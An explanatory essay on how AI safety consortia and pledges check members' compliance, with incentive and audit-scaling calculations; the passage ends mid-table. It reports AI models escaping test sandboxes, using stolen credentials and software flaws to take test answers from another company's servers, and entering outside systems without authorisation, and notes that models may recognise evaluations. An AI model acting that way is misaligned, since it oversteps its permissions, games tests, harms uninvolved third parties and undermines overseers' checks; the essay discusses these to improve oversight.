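# How AI safety consortia check their members' practices as membership grows

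## AI safety consortia and what their members have promised

An AI safety consortium is a group of AI developers that share safety commitments or standards. A commitment is a stated promise about safety practice that a member has accepted, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some consortia have an office and a budget, while others are only a signed document. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Developers have since made joint promises at a summit in Seoul, at the White House and in Paris. A much broader alliance, open to almost any organisation, has passed 120 members.

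When several companies make the same promise, someone has to check whether they keep it. This continuing work is usually called monitoring. Verification is stricter because it requires evidence, beyond the member's word, that a member is keeping a particular commitment. A group can monitor its members for years by reading their reports and asking them questions without verifying that they keep their commitments.

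### Why rivals join, and why each then has reason to hold back

Few customers or legislators can compare AI companies' safety testing, so an accident at one developer reduces trust in the others too. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises from September 2026. They wrote that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

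Fear of regulation has the same effect. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that many new AI security initiatives are trying to establish industry standards before governments step in. He is an outsider guessing at motives, but the companies do face possible regulation. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs, and that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, had appeared in the same week.

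Some risks also reach beyond the company that creates them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to clean up after it. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* relays Nvidia's account that Hugging Face reviewed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

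A careful developer can also lose control over how its model's abilities are used. Meserole (2026) described "adversarial distillation" in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. This involves training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, against the provider's terms. The new model gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

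All of this gives each developer a reason to want a group whose members behave well, but much less reason to behave well at its own expense. A developer free-rides when it enjoys the group's reputation or safety without keeping its own commitments. For example, it might sign a testing pledge, skip the expensive tests and still profit from the public's confidence in the signatories.

A small calculation, with invented figures, makes the temptation visible. Suppose that a developer saves $10 million a year by skipping part of its testing, that this raises the chance of a serious accident that year by one percentage point, and that such an accident would cost the members $3 billion in lost business between them. The group then expects to lose $30 million so that one member can save $10 million. If the loss falls equally on everyone, the member's own share depends on how many others there are:

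- in a group of two it is $15 million, and testing pays;
- in a group of six it is $5 million, and skipping pays;
- in a group of twenty it is $1.5 million;
- in a group of 120 it is $250,000.

In general, the member gains by skipping whenever c > pL/n, where c is the saving, p the added chance of an accident, L the members' total loss from an accident and n the number of members. If the group catches the member with probability q and then imposes a sanction worth S, the member gains by skipping only when c > pL/n + qS. A sanction here is any penalty for a member that falls short, from a private warning to expulsion. In the group of twenty, qS has to exceed $8.5 million to make skipping unprofitable.

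The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that all members share the loss equally. A company that causes an accident will usually lose more than the others, and the better the public can tell them apart, the weaker the temptation to free-ride. Still, it seems right that as a group grows, a member's stake in the shared reputation restrains it less, and the group has to rely more on catching violations. Members also share the cost of catching violations, so each is tempted to leave that to others too.

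Free-riding is a problem among existing members, while adverse selection affects who joins. A group that checks its members poorly tends to attract the firms with the most to hide. If joining is easy and nobody inspects, a developer with a bad testing record gains more credibility from membership than one that customers already trust. As more such firms join, membership adds less to the credibility of careful developers, who then have less reason to stay.

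### Four terms for the machinery

In peer review, staff from some members inspect another member. For example, engineers from two labs might spend a week at a third, reading its test records. This is awkward among direct competitors, and the law may make it more so. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share with one another under antitrust and export control rules.

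An audit is an assessment against stated criteria by a body outside the consortium. For example, a developer commissions an audit when it hires a testing firm to check whether its access controls work as its written policy describes.

In delegated monitoring, one body checks all members on behalf of the rest. A possible example is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would qualify if it tested models itself. Its planners are still debating whether it will, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

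Tiered membership divides members into classes with different duties and different levels of checking. A consortium could, for example, send auditors every year to members that train frontier models and accept a written declaration from members that only use them. Membership classes are common, but they do not always come with different levels of checking. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), had 180 member organisations in May 2026. Its classes include Gold, Silver and Associate, but its announcement does not tie checking to any of them.

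### The existing arrangements

| Arrangement | Began | Members at the start, and latest count | What members promise | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 4; 6 in June 2026 | To take part in, and pay for, joint work on safety standards, research and information-sharing | No checking programme in its annual report | No penalty in its annual report |
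| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16; 20 by December 2025 | To publish a policy for evaluating and reducing severe risks | Mainly each company, under its own policy | No joint penalty that METR reports; a California statute binds large developers to their own policies |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | 37; over 120 in August 2026 | To contribute tools, models or research to a common defence | Nobody, on the evidence of its website | No penalty on its website |
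| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | 6; 6 in December 2026 | Four layers of control inside and around each company | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its own board | No new legal duty; Trump calls it "morally binding" |

The first and third of these are bodies that write standards, fund research or share information. The Seoul commitments and the Accord are promises about each signatory's own conduct. Only the Accord explicitly requires outside verification of every signatory, and the group does not do the verifying itself.

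### Bodies that set standards and share information

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The Forum's *Publications* page lists Amazon and Meta as joining on 20 May 2024 and no members after them. Meserole named the same six companies to Congress in June 2026, so the Forum had grown by two members in almost three years. The Forum's *Membership* page lists evidence of safety review processes among the criteria for entry, so the Forum does look at an applicant's practices before admission.

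The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three mandates for the Forum: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to facilitate information-sharing, for which the members signed an agreement in March 2025. The Forum has published briefs on biological risk thresholds and a technical report on third-party assessments. It also now manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The Forum therefore advises on how outsiders should assess a developer and funds some of the tests they might use, but the report describes no programme for assessing the Forum's six members.

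The Forum, in its present form, would be an odd choice to inspect its members. Its board has six people, one from each member company, so any inspector on its staff would answer to the companies being inspected. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, and that money already pays for all its other work.

The Open Secure AI Alliance has grown in the opposite way. Nvidia brought it together on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Raj names 37 founding members, while SiliconANGLE put the number at roughly two dozen. About a week later, SiliconANGLE counted more than 120 members. Many are AI developers only in a loose sense. Members include Capital One, DoorDash, Visa and BlackRock, as well as Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined as of early August. On 14 September,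 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced that the Alliance had joined it.

Apparently no one checks the members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites industry, researchers and governments to join, contribute tools and work on common standards. It mentions no inspections of members, audits or grounds for removal. There is also little to inspect, since a company that has donated security software has done what it offered to do.

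The closest thing to monitoring is a proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses to the Alliance, which would analyse the reports, notify the parties affected and identify control failures that recur across the membership. Members could learn a lot about what goes wrong, but the exchange would be a weak check on any one of them because it relies on voluntary reporting. If a member kept quiet about an incident, the exchange would have no record of it unless someone else, such as the victim, reported it.

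The Agentic AI Foundation, another open body, has grown about as fast as the Alliance. It announced in October that it had passed 300 members, up from 180 in May (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Such growth is possible partly because joining commits a company to so little about its own conduct. It also suggests that most members of a consortium of more than a hundred would be firms with quite different risks from those of frontier developers, since only a few companies train frontier models.

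### Promises that each company keeps for itself

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The core promise was to publish a policy stating how the company will evaluate its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore had not published a policy that METR counted.

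That count is about the easiest check possible, since a policy is either on a company's website or it is not. Comparing what the policies contain takes more work, and METR found differences. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve address accountability, but METR defines that element as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, and it is hard to show that a company has broken an intention. METR's comparison is based on the policy texts, so it cannot show whether a company ran the evaluations it described.

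Some signatories now have a legal duty to keep their promise, which the state can enforce even if the group does not act. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. The promise remains voluntary for signatories that the law does not cover.

The newest such promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten AI companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Without a shared limit, outside testers can report what a model can do but have no agreed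 threshold to compare the result with.

### The White House Accord and its timetable

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. All of these companies except xAI and Nvidia also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but not the Accord, so neither group includes all the large developers.

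The text runs to two pages and describes four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
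2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes what the team finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company remedies the problems.

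The clause on hacking was an obvious response to earlier incidents. Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which makes the Accord a kind of consortium, though no staff have been announced. It creates no regulatory requirement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

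On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. CNA (2026), quoting the White House statement, gives them as follows (the statement lists SpaceX in the place of xAI):

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls on the alignment of models, including their access to outside systems |
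| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

These promises are the easiest to check of any the large developers have made together. A company either has or has not hired an auditor by December 31. The promise about the board meeting is less definite, because a company that aimed for January and met in April would not clearly have broken it.

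It is strange, though, that each auditor is to be in post a month before the minimum standards are due, because an audit needs criteria. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. The six auditors could therefore begin with different ideas of what a working control is, and a clean report on one company would be little help in comparing it with the others.

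Under the fourth layer, the auditor's reports go to the board committee of the audited company, and none of the four layers provides for a copy to the other five signatories. A well-run board may act on what it learns. But unless the other companies choose to publish their reports, a rival that wants to know whether they are paying for their controls before it spends heavily on its own will have to take their word for it.

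## Writing commitments that can be checked

The voluntary commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023 include one to "protect children", which is too vague for an auditor to pass or fail a company on. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen signatories on whether they had kept their commitments. It gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, a child-protection group, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have withheld the point just as reasonably, because the commitment doesn't define protection or set a standard of proof.

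A checkable commitment has five parts: the practice, the evidence that would show it, the access needed to see that evidence, a date, and the result that counts as failure. A goal that Anthropic set itself in February 2026 has four of them. The original wording is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), and it breaks down like this:

1. Practice: Anthropic would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.
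2. Evidence: a report would compare the method's findings with those of the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks.
3. Access: the goal names no outsider who may see the report or the findings behind it.
4. Date: 1 January 2027.
5. Failure: the outsiders' jailbreaks turn out to be more substantial, taken together, than the internal ones.

Anthropic says it completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Outsiders can know quite precisely what the company promised, but they have only its word that it delivered. The definition of a failing result is also less precise than it looks, because someone has to judge which set of jailbreaks is more substantial.

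### The Accord's promise about unintended access

According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal, the six signatories of the White House Accord promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". "Ensure" could mean that a single break-in breaches the promise, or only that the company must try hard to prevent one. "Unintended" does not specify whose intention matters. OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face's servers. But if a customer tells a model to break into a competitor's network, the customer intended it, and the promise arguably does not apply.

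The table divides the promise into six items. Their wording and numbers are invented, except for the date in the first row, which is the deadline the companies agreed to for having minimum internal standards in place.

| Item | Evidence | Where the evidence lies | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 31 January 2027 the company publishes a rule on which outside systems its models may enter, and whose permission counts | The rule itself | Public documents | No rule, or one that omits training, testing or customer use |
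| 2. Training and test environments have no route to the internet unless a named person has approved it | Network settings and approvals for 50 environments that the checker picks | Internal records | One open route without an approval |
| 3. An alarm sounds when a model tries to leave its environment | The checker has the model make 100 attempts at unannounced times | Tests on the model | Fewer than 95 alarms within an hour |
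| 4. The model stays inside its limits when it finds a way out | 300 simulated tasks with a route left open | Tests on the model | One unauthorised entry |
| 5. The company tells the system's owner and the consortium within 72 hours of discovering a real entry | The incident log, set against the dates of the notices | Internal records | A late or missing notice |
| 6. The company repairs the cause and repeats the tests within 30 days | Repair records and the new test results | Internal records | No new results by day 30, or a second entry from the same cause |

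An outsider could check only the first item using public information. The second addresses a weakness that has already caused trouble. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access came after Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments. A checker who sampled those environments beforehand might have found the route to the internet, but no public document would have revealed it.

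For item 4, the strength of the evidence from a clean test depends on the number of runs. If a model breaks out in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. So after 300 clean runs, the checker can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. For a model that performs a million such tasks, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 incidents. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the checker needs about 30,000 clean runs. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

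None of the six items treats a first real break-in as a failure in itself. A rule that did so would be simpler and closer to the Accord's wording, but it would give companies a reason to look less hard for break-ins or to keep quiet about the ones they found. Item 5 instead penalises companies for keeping quiet. Without item 6, a company could report ten identical break-ins on time and still pass.

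A company could also pass every item and then suffer a break-in by a route that nobody had listed, so the consortium should probably keep the broad promise alongside the items. Checkers would use the items for routine checks, and after an unforeseen incident the members could use the broad promise to decide whether to add a seventh item.

### What scoring from public documents has found

Most comparisons of AI companies have relied on public documents, the easiest evidence to collect. Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text, and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

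The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%.

The companies signed in three rounds, so the study also shows how the average changes as a group grows. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Apple joined alone in July 2024. The group's average falls from 69% with seven members to 56% with fifteen and 53% with sixteen, based on scores that all date from the end of 2024.

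The kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed, so the lower scores of late joiners don't necessarily mean that they take their promises less seriously. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all among the seven first signatories, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The seventh first signatory, Inflection AI, scored 36.7%, below the average of those that signed in September, though one company is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues also doubt that the first signatories did better only because they had more time, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

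The commitments fitted some later signatories badly. Every company promised to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although some of them largely do not develop models. The July commitments covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then released, so a company well behind the frontier would have had almost nothing to do. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

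A commitment that doesn't apply to a company can also raise that company's score. Watermarking and provenance, which help people recognise AI-made images and sound, had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92.2%, but many companies passed only because they make no models that generate images or sound. A growing consortium therefore needs a third mark, "not applicable", or its averages will count these companies as if they had kept the commitment.

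Weight security had the lowest average score, which the study gives as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the table of scores gives it full marks, which raises the average for the sixteen companies by about six points.

The Seoul commitments allow another comparison of early and late signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the signatories that had not published a safety policy by December 2025. Comparing those names with the list of original signatories shows that ten of the first sixteen had published one, as had two of the four that joined later. The later signatories were slightly less likely to have published one, but with only four of them, one more publication among them would have reversed the result.

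Even this check had borderline cases, which METR noted separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A consortium that promises "a policy" has to decide in advance whether documents like these would count.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has experts grade companies instead of using a checklist. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which concerns the control of extremely capable systems, no company scored above a D+ and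 six failed.

Executives from five of the nine signed the White House Accord two months later, and those five had scores ranging from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66. So a group of six can have very unequal members even before it grows.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.17 and DeepSeek 1.02, and both scores have since fallen by about half a point. The later edition has two more indicators than the earlier one's 35, both on current harms, so some of the fall could come from the change in indicators.

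### Whether the scores measure disclosure or conduct

Wang and colleagues concede that a company that keeps its promises without publicising them will score worse in such studies than one that writes about them well. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for keeping its protection of model weights secret. OpenAI scored zero for a programme to detect insider threats, which means only that the researchers found no public evidence of one.

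Scores based on documents can also overstate what a company does. All sixteen companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. They earned it with agreements that allow the institute to test their models, so even this point shows that an arrangement exists but gives little evidence of how much they shared.

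The 2026 incidents also support the objection. Anthropic led the July index, but its good grades did not guarantee that its test environments were closed. However, people know about its four cases because Anthropic reported them, and a company that kept quiet about similar ones might look safer today.

The objection seems right about individual scores but too strong as a case against the method. For each of the three weight-security indicators, at least one company's public documents were enough to meet it, so a company can evidently describe some of its security without compromising it. Companies also control what they publish and could correct a mistaken zero themselves. If a member is silent about something its rivals have published, the consortium has good reason to ask for the records, but not yet to impose a sanction.

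### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

A monitor also has to account for promises that change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the July index. The clearest case of a changing promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's original policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge to pause.

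*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the two texts. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It moved stronger safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing its model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and a public report, issued every three to six months, on the overall risk from its models.

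Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change:

- Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
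- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the strictest level of weight security "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave a company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

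Critics mostly objected to how firm the promise had sounded. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, anticipated this kind of complaint in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but admitted that it had been easy to get the impression of a hard commitment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

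The old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened the exception. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

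Anthropic's pause commitment was supposed to be binding, but it was hard to check because nobody could say exactly when it applied. The company replaced it with roadmap goals that have dates and stated results. These are easier to check, but Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. A consortium would want commitments that are both binding and easy to check.

Version 3.0 also made the stronger safeguards conditional on Anthropic's competitors adopting them or Anthropic having a clear lead. This is reasonable for a company that fears falling behind. But to decide whether Anthropic has kept such a promise, a monitor needs to know what safeguards its competitors have. If every member made its promises conditional in this way, nobody could check one member without checking the others.

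### Keeping track of versions

A small edit to a policy can matter as much to a monitor as a rewrite. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dated log of changes to its policy, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent versions. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

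The timing was even closer in February 2026. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 anyway, so the practical loss may have been small. But a monitor still checking the February 10 decision would have found that the threshold had been removed.

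The remaining threshold, AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, caused a different problem in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A document dated the previous day said that its newest released model had not met it, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one statement concerns a model and the other the company's research as a whole. A consortium would have to specify in the text of its commitment whether it is testing a model or a company's research as a whole. Anthropic was meanwhile considering another update to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

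A consortium could handle most of this with a few rules. It would keep its own dated copy of every commitment, including policies that members write for themselves, because a company can edit its website at any time. Checkers would apply the wording in force at the time of the conduct. Even after the interval doubled, Anthropic's three-day delay would still count as a missed deadline, though surely a trivial one.

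Loosening a promise should take longer than tightening it. A member might have to give 60 days' notice, with its reasons and a marked-up text, and wait until any check under the old wording had finished. Someone other than the member would decide whether a change is a loosening. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy in April, it described its new definition of the research threshold as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. The new definition rules out one possible reading of the old text, under which AI that doubled researchers' productivity would have met the threshold. For a monitor who had read the old text that way, the change raised the threshold.

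A commitment should state its exceptions in the main text, along with who may invoke them and what evidence they must show. Members should also be able to find a goal's old wording after the goal is completed, as they can in Anthropic's archive. For example, Anthropic's jailbreak goal covered filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the company's account of completing it describes a comparison with bounties on the biological filters. There may be a good explanation for this difference, but without the archive, nobody would know to ask about it.

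Commitments are much easier to check when all members share one text than when each has a separate policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to version 3.4, five of them from 2026. If twenty members each revised their policies at that rate, the consortium would have a hundred new texts to compare every year.

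## How the work of monitoring grows with membership

The amount of checking a consortium needs depends on who reviews whom. If each of n members reviews every other member once a year, there are n(n − 1) reviews. If three other members review each one, there are 3n. If a central body reviews everyone, there are n. The table compares these arrangements for groups of 6, 20 and 120, roughly the sizes of the White House Accord, the Seoul commitments and the Open Secure AI Alliance. It uses 8 person-weeks per review, such as four people working for two weeks. That figure is invented, as are all others in the calculations below unless a source is named.

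| Who reviews each member | Members | Reviews a year | Person-weeks in total | Person-weeks per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other member | 6 | 30 | 240 | 40 |
| Every other member | 20 | 380 | 3,040 | 152 |
| Every other member | 120 | 14,280 | 114,240 | 952 |
| Three other members | 6 | 18 | 144 | 24 |
| Three other members | 20 | 60 | 480 | 24 |
| Three other members | 120 | 360 | 2,880 | 24 |
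| A central body | 6 | 6 | 48 | 8 |
| A central body | 20 | 20 | 160 | 8 |
| A central body | 120 | 120 | 960 | 8 |

Six companies could just about manage to review each other, since each would spend 40 person-weeks a year on reviews, a little less than one full-time job. In a group of 120, each member would need about 21 full-time reviewers and would receive 119 visits a year, more than two a week. If each pair of companies signed a confidentiality agreement first, the group would need 7,140 agreements.

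If three other members or a central body review each company, the work per member stays the same as the group grows. Both arrangements delegate the checking. When three companies review another in a group of 120, the remaining 116 have to trust the three reviewers.

The amount of monitoring per member stays constant only if the total budget grows with the group. Suppose a central body has two full-time reviewers, enough for about 12 reviews a year. It could review each of 6 members twice a year, each of 20 members every 20 months, or each of 120 members every ten years. Membership can grow much faster than any central body can hire reviewers, as the Open Secure AI Alliance's did in roughly its first week.

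### The largest group that a fixed number of reviews can deter

A consortium doesn't have to review everyone every year if the risk of a review is enough to make members behave. Suppose that a member gains G by skipping a safeguard for a year. The consortium chooses members at random, and each has a probability q of receiving a review that year. If the member has skipped the safeguard, reviewers notice with probability d, and the member then loses L through penalties, lost business or both. Skipping brings a certain gain of G and an expected loss of q·d·L, so a member that cares only about money complies if

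q·d·L ≥ G.

With B reviews a year, and no more than one per member, q is B/n. Substituting this and solving for n gives the largest group that the consortium can hold to its word:

n ≤ B·d·L/G.

With 12 reviews a year, a 60% chance that reviewers notice the breach, and a loss five times the gain, the limit is 12 × 0.6 × 5 = 36 members. A larger group needs a heavier loss, as the next table shows for the same 12 reviews.

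| Members | Chance of a review this year | Chance of catching a breach this year | Smallest L/G that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 60% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 36 | 33% | 20% | 5 |
| 120 | 10% | 6% | 16.7 |

(The six-member row counts only one review per member, although the budget would pay for two.)

The last column also shows how many years, on average, a member that skips the safeguard every year will go before reviewers catch it. In the group of 120, this is 16.7 years. The member gains G in each of those years, and the penalty has to cancel all of those gains.

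A voluntary group may struggle to impose a loss that large. If expulsion is its heaviest penalty, L is the future value of membership. For a company that values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year, a permanent benefit is worth ten times its yearly amount, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. For expulsion to deter members in the group of 120, membership would have to be worth about 1.7 times as much each year as skipping the safeguard. Membership seems unlikely to be worth that much in a group that almost anyone can join.

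The alternative is to review more members. With L/G still at 5, the group has to review a third of its members each year, whatever its size. That means 2 reviews for 6 members, 7 for 20 and 40 for 120. Forty reviews take 320 person-weeks, which is a year's work for about seven full-time staff.

Shorter reviews might also help, because the limit depends on the product of B and d. If the consortium halves the length of its reviews, it can do 24 a year. The limit then rises from 36 members to 48 if reviewers notice a breach 40% of the time, but falls to 30 if they notice one only 25% of the time. Rushing probably makes some checks, such as whether a rule exists, less unreliable than it makes a search through test records.

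All of this depends on members not knowing when they will be reviewed. Under a fixed ten-year schedule, a company reviewed last year could relax for the next nine years, unless reviewers also examined its old records.

The same basic relationship between group size and checking appears in much more general models. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) studied groups whose members repeatedly decide whether to cooperate, and where bad luck sometimes makes a cooperating member look like a cheat. They proved that the information needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the number of members. They also found that random audits come close to the best use of a limited capacity to observe. A bigger group can make up for poor information only if its members care more about the future.

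Their main example of a large group that does cooperate is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers. The federation monitors each producer's sales. It can search the premises of producers that break its rules, impound their syrup and fine them, and they can eventually lose their farms. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent enforcement, but few AI companies would give a consortium such powers.

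### Who pays for the reviews

If the review budget has to grow in proportion to membership, someone has to pay for the increase. The best-known reason for pessimism comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people will not pay for something that benefits their whole group "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small", or unless coercion or some other special device makes them pay. Ostrom quotes the passage in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* and notes that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

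An example shows the argument's strength and its limits. Suppose that a person-week costs $5,000, so a review costs $40,000. Suppose also that adequate monitoring saves the group the $30 million a year in expected accident losses from the earlier free-riding example, and that members share the savings equally.

| Members | Reviews needed at L/G = 5 | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
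| 6 | 2 | $80,000 | $5 million |
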